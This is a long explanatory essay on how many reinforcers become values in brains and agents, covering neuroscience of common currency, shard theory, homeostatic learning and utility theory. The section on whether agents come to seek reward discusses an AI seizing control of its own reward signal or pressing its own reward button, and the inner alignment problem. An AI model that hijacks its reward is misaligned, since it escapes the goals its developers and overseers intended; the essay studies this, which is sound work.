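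Rolls holds that the brain does not reduce its many reinforcers to a common currency, although he was part of a team that found something like one in 2010. In that study, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex rose with pleasantness at almost the same rate for a taste in the mouth as for warmth on the hand. Rolls accepts a common scale but thinks that each reward keeps its own identity. A common currency would lose that identity, which the brain still needs after choosing water in order to direct the body to it. He also argues that evolution favored similar scales because an animal would never get round to its other needs if one reward always outweighed the rest.

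The disagreement is therefore only about whether any neurons represent how good something is regardless of what it is. Brain scans can't easily settle this, because each point in the image averages over a huge number of neurons, and separate neurons for food and money could lie side by side. Daniel McNamee and colleagues (2013) trained a computer program to read value from the fine pattern of activity for one kind of good, then tested it on another kind. The program could still read value from activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but patterns in a neighbouring area were specific to the kind of good. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found both types of neuron in monkeys. Some fired according to the value of one particular juice, and others according to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.

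Another approach is to check whether people's choices are consistent, as they would be if people compared options on a stable common scale. Suppose a child chooses three bags of crisps and one juice when she could have had two of each. If she later chooses two of each over four bags and one juice, she has contradicted herself, provided she always prefers more crisps to fewer. William Harbaugh and colleagues (2001) gave children and students a series of choices like this. Eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the students, and even seven-year-olds were much more consistent than random choices would have been.

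Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) gave a similar test to people with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe contradicted themselves more than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. This is stronger evidence than a scan would give that the region helps people choose consistently. But consistent choices don't prove that the brain uses a common scale, since a child who always took the most juice would also pass. Such tests are also too short for a person's needs to change much.

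### Do needs vote on actions or train them?

A dispute in 2025 was about an earlier step, how needs influence choices in the first place. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of essays on a science blog, proposes that each need has its own control system, or "governor", that works much like a thermostat. A governor votes for actions that it predicts will reduce its need and against actions that it predicts will increase it. Each vote is a number for or against an action, and the action with the most votes normally wins.

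Slime Mold Time Mold argue that the brain has no general reward or value. They imagine a mouse in a cage with a red lever that heats the cage and a blue lever that cools it. If the mouse learned only a general value for each lever, it would learn while too hot that red is bad and blue is good. It would press blue until the cage was too cold and blue had lost its value. Neither lever would then seem worth pressing, and the mouse would stay cold. With governors, the mouse would learn what each lever does to its temperature. One governor would use that information when the mouse was cold, and another when it was hot.

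The example is a good argument against storing one fixed value for each lever, but a weaker one against reward, because a learner that keeps a separate value estimate for each kind of reward, or remembers what each lever does, would also avoid the trap. Adding up votes also puts the needs on a shared scale, even if the total isn't called a value. The remaining dispute is about how the animal learns.

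Byrnes (2025), in *Re SMTM*, replies that needs affect voluntary behaviour by contributing to a reward signal, which then trains the animal's behaviour. Needs can also trigger reflexes and draw attention, as a full bladder does. He thinks the brain attaches value to expected consequences as well as to actions, so a cold mouse can press the red lever because it expects relief. He adds that people learn many things, such as spelling, that aren't tied to any one need. Slime Mold Time Mold's partial answer is that praise at school can win the votes of governors concerned with status.

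There is some direct evidence that needs affect reward and punishment. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided having their AgRP neurons activated, as they would if the activity were a punishment. Bacharach and colleagues studied how these neurons strengthen the dopamine response to food. Of the six pathways from AgRP neurons that they stimulated, the one to the paraventricular hypothalamus had by far the largest effect. When they silenced dopamine neurons each time a mouse approached food, the mouse ate much less but approached just as often. Hunger may therefore influence some actions without a dopamine response at that moment, although earlier dopamine responses could have trained the approach.

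The experiments on incentive learning are harder to explain with the voting account. Rats that had only ever tasted a sweet drink while thirsty kept pressing a lever for it when they had plenty of water. On the voting account, the thirst governor should have stopped voting for the lever as soon as the rats were no longer thirsty. Byrnes's account implies that if reward had trained the rats to press, the habit could outlast the thirst. The Dead Sea experiment, in which rats ran to the salt lever, fits the voting account better, provided that a sodium governor had learned what the lever predicted while the rats had no need for salt. Byrnes can explain that result too, but only with his additional proposal that the brain makes narrow predictions about events such as salt reaching the tongue.

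Slime Mold Time Mold also suggest that an action continues only while it beats the action with the next most votes by some margin. Someone with 151 votes for drinking coffee and 152 for catching a bus would stand still and miss the bus. Richman's mice, by contrast, kept choosing when their needs were nearly equal, and mostly repeated their previous choice. The voting account could accommodate this if whatever the animal is already doing received extra votes. Byrnes's account doesn't predict the long runs of repeated choices either, because it offers no obvious reason to stay with one of two plans of almost equal value.

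### Not drinking now to avoid needing a toilet later

Byrnes tests the voting account with an example. He sometimes doesn't drink water because he doesn't want to need a toilet later. When he makes that choice, his bladder is comfortable, so the governor for urination has nothing to correct. He asks how that governor could be responsible for the decision, and adds that he may have misunderstood this part of the theory.

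The objection works if votes depend only on present need, but Slime Mold Time Mold also say that governors can vote against actions that would create a need. For example, people avoid touching an electric fence even when they aren't in pain. Similarly, the bladder governor could vote against a drink because it predicts discomfort later. Suppose a thirsty woman is about to board a coach with no toilet. A drink might get 5 votes from thirst and −7 from the predicted discomfort, so she wouldn't drink. On a coach with a toilet, the predicted discomfort might contribute only −1, so she would.

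It is less clear how the governor would learn to make this prediction. When the woman drank before earlier journeys, her bladder was comfortable, and the discomfort came an hour or two later. Slime Mold Time Mold leave open how much a governor learns while it has no need to correct. In their example, a cold person walks up to a campfire. The governor that prevents overheating may learn little from this and have to learn about campfires again in summer.

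The delay is a problem for both accounts. If a learner discounts the future by 1% a minute, discomfort 90 minutes away still counts for about 40% of its full weight, but at 10% a minute it counts for less than a ten-thousandth. Even with little discounting, the learner has to connect the discomfort with the drink rather than with something that happened in between. People can do this because they know that drinking fills the bladder and can imagine the journey.

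In Byrnes's account, the woman imagines being stuck on the coach, and what she has learned from past discomfort makes the thought unpleasant, which counts against drinking. Slime Mold Time Mold likewise say that governors use a model of the world to predict what will happen. Governors presumably share one model, since it would be wasteful for each to have its own model of coaches and toilets. If so, the two accounts look very similar. In both, the woman predicts the outcome, weighs the thirst against the discomfort, and doesn't drink.

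The example therefore doesn't show which account is right. A better test would remove one need after a habit had formed. Suppose a coach driver has avoided drinking before work for years and then has a catheter fitted, so that a full bladder no longer bothers him. If his bladder governor had been voting against each drink, he should start drinking normally on the first day. If past rewards and punishments had made him generally reluctant to drink before work, the reluctance should fade only over several journeys. The test would work only if he acted without much thought, because if he thought about the catheter, he would drink normally on either account.

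### One scale, many needs

The brain can compare options on a shared scale without merging its needs before it chooses. The reward-bases learner, for example, keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward and adds them up only when it has to choose. Keeping needs separate until then helps keep the values on the shared scale up to date, because a drink can lose value as thirst subsides while a meal is worth as much as before.

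Levy and Glimcher's scans suggest an arrangement of this kind, with partly separate regions for food and money and a shared region for both. Dopamine responses to cues seem to fit it too, because hunger can adjust one kind of input to neurons that handle several kinds. When Mamaligas and colleagues activated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice, the share of dopamine neurons that responded to the food tone rose from about half to 87%.

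None of this shows that a single scale covers every need. The attacks on pups seem to depend on a more specialised circuit, and *Balancing acts*, a review of the lateral hypothalamus, reports that far less is known about how the brain coordinates such circuits than about the circuits themselves. Exchange rates are one way to test how far the scale extends. If a mouse values a drop of water as much as two drops of liquid food, and a drop of food as much as three seconds of warmth, then on a common scale a drop of water should be worth six seconds of warmth. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that monkeys' exchange rates for three juices multiplied in this way, but all three juices quench thirst. If the rates for water, food and warmth didn't multiply while the animal's needs stayed the same, its brain would probably be comparing them in pairs rather than on a common scale.

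## How do reinforcers become lasting values?

A mouse that has drunk enough water stops choosing it, and nothing suggests that the mouse cares about water again until it gets thirsty. People care about many things more steadily. The hill walker will remember a friend's birthday even in a week when she has seen enough of people. If reinforcement shapes what an agent cares about, a reward lasting a few seconds must somehow influence the agent for years.

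Persistence alone doesn't show that an agent has a value. The rats kept pressing a lever for a sweet drink when they were no longer thirsty, but they cut back after tasting it again, so they were probably just acting on out-of-date information. Better evidence would be an agent finding new ways to get the same thing when the old ones failed, or avoiding experiences that would make it stop caring about that thing.

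### From a taste of juice to a shard

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts with a baby whose cortex has more or less random connections and whose inborn circuits produce reward when sugar touches the tongue. When the baby happens to get some juice, the reward sets off credit assignment, the process that selects which recent thoughts and movements to strengthen. *Shard Theory* suggests that the inborn rule for credit assignment could be very crude, such as strengthening whatever was active during the last 30 seconds but not just before then.

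Such a rule also strengthens irrelevant movements, but the effect doesn't build up. Suppose the baby reaches for a juice pouch 10 times and kicks 10 times, and each movement gains a point when juice follows and loses one when it doesn't. If juice follows 8 of the reaches and 5 of the kicks, reaching gains 6 points and kicking gains none.

Over the following months the baby learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to move around until one comes into view, then to work out where one might be. These responses become linked. If crying brings an adult with a pouch, the sight of the pouch triggers reaching, and the juice strengthens both responses. Pope and Turner call the result a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in contexts like those where it was reinforced.

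They think that most shards come to be about things in the world, such as juice, rather than the taste or the reward. The inborn circuits detect sugar but can't represent pouches or fridges. The cortex learns to represent these things, perhaps mainly by predicting what the baby will see and hear next, which gives it far more to learn from than occasional rewards. Reward can then strengthen plans that involve juice as an object. A child with such plans could look for juice in the fridge of a house she has never visited, which is the kind of flexibility we would expect of a value.

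Pope and Turner also argue that the genome can't directly build in a value such as fear of death, because it can't predict where in the brain the concept of death will form. One critic objected that genes influence people's political attitudes, even though no gene contains the concept of a political party. Turner replied that mathematical ability is partly inherited too, although evolution is unlikely to have built in mathematics. Genes could affect both by changing how the brain learns, so a partly inherited attitude isn't necessarily hardwired.

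### When several shards are active

An adult has many shards, and one situation can activate several. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for and against plans, and reinforcement determines how strongly each one bids. Readers noticed that this resembles the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's description of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its brain send competing signals to the striatum for actions such as mating or fleeing, and the strongest signal determines what the lamprey does. The resemblance makes bidding a more plausible mechanism, but the lamprey's options are basic behaviours, not learned values.

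According to the overview, the larger shards in people can involve planning, and the competition between them becomes more like a negotiation. In one example, a student who dislikes her own selfish streak turns down the best law school that accepted her. She expects a career in a big law firm to reward selfishness and make her more selfish. Her other values still have enough influence to lead her to a choice that protects them.

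This would help explain how values last. A shard that nothing reinforces should fade, as a dog trainer's click loses its effect when food no longer follows it. Someone who can foresee this might arrange her life to prevent it, for example by making regular plans with an old friend. But the law student example is weak evidence for shards in particular. An agent with the single fixed aim of helping others would also avoid becoming selfish, since a selfish version of itself would help fewer people.

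The overview's example of a drinker fits the theory better. He stays away from bars for weeks, then comes across alcohol and drinks heavily. If one influence on his decisions is activated mainly by the sight or smell of alcohol, both the avoidance and the relapse make sense. A person with one stable set of preferences would have less reason to alternate between them.

None of this is direct evidence that brains contain shards. According to the overview, shard theory is a research programme that will probably not work out, though the rival theories are no better supported. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging each of the theory's claims separately. For example, context could strongly affect which values influence a decision even if nothing in the brain resembles a negotiation.

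### Does the agent come to seek reward?

In 2022, Turner argued that an agent trained with reward will not necessarily end up seeking reward, contrary to a common assumption in AI research. Suppose you go for pizza with friends. On the way you think that it will be fun to see them, that the pizza place is nearby and that you need to take out your wallet. When the pizza tastes good, the reward strengthens thoughts like these. Few of them are about reward, so you become keener on pizza and on your friends. If you had been thinking about how good the pizza would make you feel, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and you might gradually have come to care more about feeling good.

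Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without the pizza to getting the pizza without the reward. He concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself. For food, the theory therefore seems to need to allow for people who care about how they feel, although the concession is not decisive because pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal. Other values would probably be different, since few parents would choose feeling sure that their child was safe over the child actually being safe.

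Turner argues that a reflective agent can have a reason not to go straight for reward, even after working out that reward lies behind everything it has learned to like. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually learns what the button does. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to care about the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Many people avoid heroin for a similar reason. They expect it to be intensely rewarding and to displace everything else they care about.

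The reply works only if other values form first and the agent can foresee what the reward would do to it. Turner accepts this, and says that one should keep the button away from an AI, and cocaine away from a baby, until they can understand the consequences. He has since conceded that a language model may already know about reward from its reading before anyone rewards it, so the order that protects people may not protect the model. (Whether trained AI models do seek reward is a question for experiments.)

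Byrnes has a different reason for taking the objection seriously. In his theory, the brain learns to predict how rewarding each plan will be and favours the plans with the highest predicted reward. If those predictions became perfectly accurate, the agent would favour a plan to seize control of its own reward over any other. If they remain inaccurate, the agent may never do this, but then it is pursuing something other than what its reward system rewards. Turner's robot is in this second position. It doesn't pursue the button because it cares about rubbish instead, but its designer can only hope that it learned to care about rubbish and not something else.

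### Hardwired circuits that respond to thoughts

Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that the cortex learns from scratch and that inborn circuits supply the reward. In *Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he says the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain. But he gives the small steering subsystem more influence than shard theory does, because he thinks it can respond to what an animal is thinking about as well as to what happens to the animal.

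Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, described three ways hardwired circuits might detect a thought about salt. He preferred the one that uses a separate learner, which receives signals from the taste buds and from many neurons in the cortex. It learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before a salty taste. When the animal later imagines or remembers salt, some of the same patterns recur, and the learner signals a thought about salt. If the animal is short of sodium, a hardwired rule then produces reward.

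The taste of salt can train a detector for the concept of salt, so the genome doesn't have to specify where that concept will form. This is an answer to the argument that the genome can't locate a learned concept. But the training requires a bodily signal, and no sense organ detects that an animal has died, so fear of death would still need another explanation.

If thoughts are rewarded, a hungry animal could sit and daydream about food. After readers pointed out this problem, Byrnes proposed that the reward depends on changes in how strongly the animal expects the taste. Suppose a rat's expectation of salt rises from 0 to 0.4 when it first thinks of getting some, and to 1 when the idea becomes a definite plan. The rat receives rewards of 0.4 and then 0.6. If it drops the plan, the expectation falls back to 0 and it receives −1. Daydreaming therefore produces no net reward, and the rat does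 best to follow through and get the salt.

Byrnes later decided this was right for some situations but probably did not explain why the rats in the Dead Sea experiment approached the salt lever. In 2024 he marked the whole post as out of date and referred readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The disagreement the original post started is still useful because it concerns what it would mean for reward to give an agent the right goal.

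### Did evolution give rats a goal?

The post begins with rats' sudden attraction to a cue for salt the first time they needed it. Seeking salt when short of sodium would help a rat survive, and Byrnes wrote of the genome's attempt to make rats do this: "That goal was installed!" He was interested because AI developers face what he calls the inner alignment problem, which is how to ensure that an agent actually pursues the goal its programmer intended.

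Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, replied in the comments that this was technically false, and dangerous to forget. Evolution selected rats only for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that reach later generations through their own offspring and those of their relatives. Rats have no concept of fitness, but they do have complicated machinery that, among other things, makes an imagined taste attractive in circumstances that earlier rats often faced. He thinks this looks like a simple goal only because people have similar machinery and can easily put themselves in the rat's place.

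Byrnes answered that he and Yudkowsky were using different analogies. Yudkowsky compares evolution to the process that trains an AI system, and the whole rat brain to the trained system. By that analogy evolution failed, because it selected for fitness but didn't produce rats that pursue fitness. Byrnes compares the genome to code written by a programmer, who builds a general learning system, like the rat's cortex, and then writes a steering system to direct it. The programmer succeeds if the learning system ends up pursuing what the steering system was meant to make it pursue. If that was to eat salt when short of sodium, the rats came close.

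The two claims are compatible, and both could help to predict what an AI system will do. A developer who trains a system by selecting whatever scores well is in roughly the position that Yudkowsky gives evolution. A programmer who could write the reward circuits of a brain-like learner directly would be closer to the position that Byrnes gives the genome. Byrnes suggests that such a programmer might build a detector for certain thoughts, like the one he thinks the brain has for salt, and reward the AI for having them. He says he doesn't know whether this would be a good idea.

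Even by Byrnes's standard, the rats' goal differs slightly from the useful one. Sodium-depleted rats like lithium chloride, which tastes salty but contains no sodium, so they seek saltiness rather than sodium itself. This matters little in the wild, where almost anything that tastes strongly of salt contains sodium. Another commenter reasonably concluded from both sides of the exchange that a genome can install fairly specific goals, such as salt balance, but may be unable to install one as abstract as fitness. Wanting offspring for the sake of fitness would probably have helped people's ancestors, but evolution did not produce that desire.

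The exchange suggests that there are many primary reinforcers because evolution could not make fitness itself rewarding. It could, however, make saltiness, sweetness, warmth and other things rewarding if bodies could detect them and they usually went with survival.

### Goals as set points

A law student may work for years towards a career she has never experienced, with very little reward for months at a time. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield argue that reinforcement learning explains this badly, because it would require her to compare a huge number of possible futures and pick the one with the most reward. They think she is more likely to first choose the goal of becoming a lawyer and then do whatever brings her closer to it.

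They borrow the mathematics of homeostatic reinforcement learning but propose that people also form new set points as they learn, for example for financial security, moral worth or professional status. In this account, passing an exam is rewarding to a student because it brings her closer to her goal of being a lawyer. Her progress is rewarding because she has the goal, so reward isn't her reason for pursuing it.

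Juechems and colleagues tested part of the idea with a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The payoff depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. With 2 lions and 6 elephants, one more lion would raise the payoff from 2 to 3, while three more elephants would leave it unchanged. People weighed the size of each offer and the imbalance in their zoo about equally. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was higher the more a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals.

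This shows that people can track how far they are from a balanced state, but not that they set such targets for themselves, because the game rewarded balance. Juechems and Summerfield also acknowledge that both animals were ultimately converted into money. Another of their examples is a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers seemed to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when fares were plentiful. Henry Farber later analysed records of far more trips and found that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more, which weakens the example.

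Set points explain well why someone persists with an unfinished task, but they are less convincing as an explanation of values that can't be completed. The hill walker's wish for company might work like thirst. If so, after a long weekend with a friend she would want to see that friend less, which seems right, but she would still care just as much whether the friend was well.

The proposal also leaves open where the goals come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, it would be circular to say that the student chose the goal for its reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs may lead to simple goals, which require more complex ones, and that friends and advertisers supply others. They say they don't know how people set goals and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. Shard theory could fill this gap, since reinforcement might determine which goals a person adopts,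 while the distance to the goal explains how she pursues it. The theory would then have to explain why people adopt goals that have never brought them any reward.

### Learning what matters without being rewarded

This is close to psychology's main objection to shard theory. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* accepts that context affects what people learn from reward, but argues that the theory neglects the influence of conscious goals and beliefs. A child may reach for a juice box automatically, then stop because it belongs to someone else. People also learn much of what guides their long-term plans by watching and listening to others. Parents can reward a child for eating broccoli, but can also explain what a healthy meal contains.

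Shard theory allows for conscious plans. Pope and Turner would say that the child has a shard concerned with other people's feelings, which activates when the child thinks about the juice's owner. Similarly, a shard concerned with health could lead someone to avoid walking past a sweet shop. Shard theory doesn't predict that such plans always win, so the critique's reply that people wouldn't need diets if they did is hardly a point against it.

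A fact can also change what someone wants, which is harder to explain. De Font Reaulx, who proposed a rival account in 2026, describes a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. She hasn't eaten the doughnut or had any bad experience with it. In his account, rewards are evidence about how good things are, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Other evidence, such as a label, can therefore change her estimate directly.

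A shard theorist could answer that the label activated an existing concern about weight or health, which now counts against the doughnut, without making the doughnut less attractive in itself. Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by showing the same label to people who have no such concern. Shard theory predicts that the label would not affect them unless it connected the doughnut with something else they already cared about. But De Font Reaulx's account might make the same prediction if only people who believe that calories are bad for them treat calories as evidence that the doughnut is bad.

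The overview acknowledges a related gap in shard theory. As people get older, they become better at recognising which of their past decisions were mistakes, sometimes years afterwards and without any new punishment. The inborn circuits that assign credit in shard theory would have no access to this new understanding, so the theory has no good explanation of how thinking back over her twenties can change what a person cares about. One commenter on the critique thought that shard theory correctly describes very simple learners, but wondered whether larger and longer-lived ones might develop higher-level goals. If so, the theory would explain how values begin better than it explains how adults revise them.

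### How many values should many reinforcers produce?

On these accounts, a single reinforcer could give an agent several competing values. According to the overview, a crude rule for assigning credit will strengthen everything the baby can represent that reliably helps to bring about the reward. Sweetness alone could therefore make a child care about juice, her grandmother's kitchen and a particular shop. These values can conflict, for example when she has to choose between going to the shop and going to her grandmother's house.

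Several reinforcers can also contribute to one value. Suppose a child visits her grandmother 30 times and gets a hug every time, juice on 20 visits and a seat by a warm fire on 10. If each reward strengthens her attachment by the same amount, half of it comes from touch, a third from sweetness and a sixth from warmth. If her grandmother stops buying juice, the hugs and the fire still provide two-thirds of the support for that attachment. Values with several sources should therefore last longer, which may be one reason attachments to people outlast most tastes in food.

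Having many reinforcers could even favour a single value, an interest in reward itself. If a person receives each of ten kinds of reward 50 times, reward strengthens thoughts about pizza at most 50 times, because they come before only one kind. The thought "this will feel good" could come before all ten kinds, so reward could strengthen it 500 times. Turner recognises that varied training might have this effect, but replies that it also strengthens an interest in each rewarded activity, and that an interest in reward is only one of the motives that could result. Timing probably matters as well. A baby presumably wants milk and her mother long before she can think about feeling good in general, so those values have a head start.

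The number of values an agent forms should therefore depend on how its rewards occur together as well as on how many kinds there are. Researchers could test this by raising two groups of puppies with the same food, petting and play. One person would provide all three to the first group, while three people would provide one each to the second. If the reinforcement accounts are right, the first group should become strongly attached to one person, and the second more weakly attached to three. When a machine then took over the feeding, the first group's attachment should weaken only slightly, while the second group should lose much of its interest in the person who used to feed it. If that interest lasted just as long without further reward, the attachment would no longer depend on the reinforcer that created it.

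## Do many reinforcers rule out a single objective?

A puppy attached to three people has to choose between them when they all call at once. It may still be maximising one quantity, as a household may be when it divides its money between heating and food, and only inconsistent choices would rule that out.

### Why a changing appetite proves little

A rat chooses sugar over brine when it has plenty of sodium, and brine over sugar when it is depleted. Brine does something for a depleted body that it doesn't do for a well-supplied one, so the rat faces different options in the two states. Its choices look inconsistent if sugar and brine are each given a single fixed value, but one value for each taste in each state is enough to describe them, as in the reward-bases model. An observer who recorded the rat's sodium level would see one consistent set of preferences.

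However, with enough extra detail, any behaviour can be made to look consistent. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two options, one for each route, removes the conflict. If the idea of an objective is to rule out any behaviour, the added detail should be something an observer can measure without looking at the choices. Sodium level qualifies, because an experimenter can change it with an injection and predict what the rat will do next.

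### When one number is enough

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number for each outcome can represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It can't simply have no view.
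- Transitivity: if it prefers water to juice and juice to milk, it prefers water to milk.
- Independence: if it prefers water to juice, it also prefers a coin toss between water and bread to a coin toss between juice and bread.
- Continuity: if it prefers water to juice and juice to milk, some gamble between water and milk is exactly as good as juice.

Continuity makes it possible to work out the numbers. Suppose water has a value of 1 and milk 0. If the agent is indifferent between juice and a gamble with a 70% chance of water and a 30% chance of milk, juice has a value of 0.7. These numbers are utilities, and an agent that meets all four conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

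None of the four conditions depends on where the preferences came from. Preferences may or may not meet all four, whether they come from one reinforcer or a hundred. We therefore can't determine whether an animal has a single objective by counting its reinforcers.

Kahneman and Tversky showed that people often violate the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person with consistent goals can still make inconsistent choices by mistake. That is reasonable, but it makes the question harder to settle by experiment, because an observer has to decide which inconsistencies to count as mistakes.

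### Rewards that add up over time

These utilities are assigned to whole histories, such as everything that happens to a rat in a day. A reinforcement learner receives its reward one step at a time and tries to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of in this way.

The four conditions are enough for a reward of some kind. The reward for each step could be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But the learner might have to remember its entire past to calculate it. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must also meet a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. When all five hold, and only then, the utility of a history divides up like this:

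utility of a history = reward for the first step + γ × utility of the rest

Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the first step. Adding the same first step to two histories can therefore shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it.

Even one need can violate this condition. Suppose a thirsty rat has a record only of its actions. A drink is worth 3 and a meal is worth 1. After one drink the rat is no longer thirsty, so another drink is worth 0, while a meal is still worth 1. The value of a drink minus that of a meal has gone from +2 to −1, which would require a γ of −0.5. If the rat also senses its thirst, the problem disappears, because drinking when thirsty and drinking when not thirsty are then different steps with different rewards. Bowling and colleagues use the same kind of fix for an agent that dislikes risk.

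*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* extends their result to an agent with several needs. The agent's state includes its "stock", here a list of the gaps between its bodily levels and their set points. Its goal is to end up with the lowest possible drive. The proof supplies a reward for each step that makes this an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so an agent with many needs can have a single objective. Without discounting, the reward is the fall in drive, as Keramati and Gutkin had proposed.

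When future rewards are discounted, the result is guaranteed only if every gap grows by a fixed proportion at each step, which is not how bodies lose water or salt. Even then, the guarantee covers drive defined as a distance, but not as the square of that distance.

Some goals can't be expressed as a reward. An animal might accept a plan only if it is certain not to run out of water, and find all other plans equally bad. It would then prefer a safe plan to a risky one. But if a coin toss decided whether the chosen plan was replaced with a second risky one, both choices would be equally unacceptable, which violates the independence axiom. No reward can reproduce this preference, even if the animal's state includes its water supply. Real animals can't be this strict, though, because no plan is completely safe.

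### The case against a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In its example, a squirrel that only wants to minimise its hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about their location. The paper adds that one reward can represent several objectives as a weighted combination. Sutton, a co-author, had gone further in 2015, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

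Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a weighted sum can never select some sensible compromises. Suppose an animal is short of 10 units of water and 10 of salt and has time to visit one place:

| Place | Water | Salt | Sum with equal weights | Drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10.0 |
| Salt lick | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10.0 |
| Marsh | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 |

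The marsh is the only place that helps with both needs, but no choice of weights ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, the marsh always scores 4, while the better of the other two places always scores at least 5. This is a good argument against fixed weights but not against using one number, because drive is also one number, and going to the marsh reduces it the most.

Another of their examples is a strict order of priority, in which a second need matters only when the options tie on the first. An animal might prefer even a tiny reduction in its risk of suffocating to any amount of food. This violates continuity, and if both quantities vary smoothly, no single number can represent the animal's preferences. But animals seem to make trade-offs even when the stakes are high. Hungry mice, for instance, spent more time in a chamber that smelled of fox if it contained food.

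Bowling and colleagues discuss the related goal of maximising one thing while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible without losing water on average. Plan A brings 4 units of food and 1 of water. Plan B brings 10 units of food but loses 1 of water, so the animal chooses A. Now suppose there is an even chance that either plan will be replaced by a trip to a river, which brings 3 units of water and no food. Plan A then averages 2 units of food and 2 of water, and plan B averages 5 of food and 1 of water. Both are within the limit, so the animal switches to B, which violates independence.

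Engineers set goals like this for machines, but an animal that runs out of water half the time does not benefit from having too much the rest of the time. A limit that applied to every outcome would make more sense for a body, and a single reward could approximate it with a severe penalty for breaking it.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, pointing out that even salt affects several separate signals, from the tongue, the gut and the blood. They argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But if pain reduces an agent's reward a lot every second and hunger reduces it a little every hour, maximising that single reward would make the agent deal with the pain first.

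They accept that part of the brain may use something like a common currency, but object that the exchange rates change with the animal's needs. A single objective that depends on bodily state would also have changing exchange rates, so this argument has the same weakness as the one from salt appetite.

A stronger objection is that an agent's preferences may be incomplete. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who represents a goal as a reward has to assume that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers think can't be compared. An agent made of several parts might have similar gaps in its preferences.

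### Components with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* describes an agent made of components, each of which can block any change that is worse by its own standard. Suppose one component scores meals for water and another scores them for salt:

| Meal | Water score | Salt score |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | 1 | 2 |
| Soup | 2 | 3 |
| Melon | 3 | 1 |

If the agent has porridge, it will swap it for soup, which scores higher on both salt and water. It won't swap porridge or soup for melon, because the salt score would fall, and it won't swap melon for porridge or soup, because the water score would fall. It therefore prefers soup to porridge but doesn't rank melon against either.

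No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference between two meals meant that they had equal utility, melon would have the same utility as both porridge and soup. Porridge and soup would then have equal utility, but the agent prefers soup.

Even so, no series of swaps can trick this agent into ending up with a worse meal than it started with, because it never accepts a swap that lowers either score. This counters a common argument for utility functions, which is that agents without one can be tricked into wasting their resources.

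Describing the agent's preferences takes two numbers for each meal instead of one. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) proves more generally that, without the completeness condition, a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks the first option higher.

A small bonus can reveal whether an animal is indifferent between two options or can't rank them. An animal that has soup and is indifferent between soup and melon should swap if the melon is made slightly bigger, while one that can't rank them should still refuse. Researchers would need many trials, because an animal's choices vary even when nothing has changed.

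Existing experiments offer little support for strict vetoes. Richman's hungry and thirsty mice usually repeated their last choice, as an agent with vetoes would. But they sometimes switched between food and water when neither had improved, which such an agent would never do.

### Would the components merge?

An agent that nobody can exploit can still miss out on gains. Suppose it can trade 1 unit of water for 3 of salt, and 1 unit of salt for 3 of water. Its water component blocks the first trade and its salt component blocks the second, although making both would leave the agent with 2 more units of each.

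Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, argues that sufficiently intelligent components would find a way to get those gains, for example by agreeing in advance to accept both swaps. Wentworth's side of the dialogue points out that the pancreas and the thalamus still won't make deals over the body's energy. Soares accepts that many existing systems miss such gains.

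Wentworth later changed his mind about intelligent agents. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that components with vetoes can all do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In the three-meal example, the salt component could stop blocking swaps from porridge to melon if the water component stopped blocking swaps from melon to soup. The agent would then rank soup first, melon second and porridge third.

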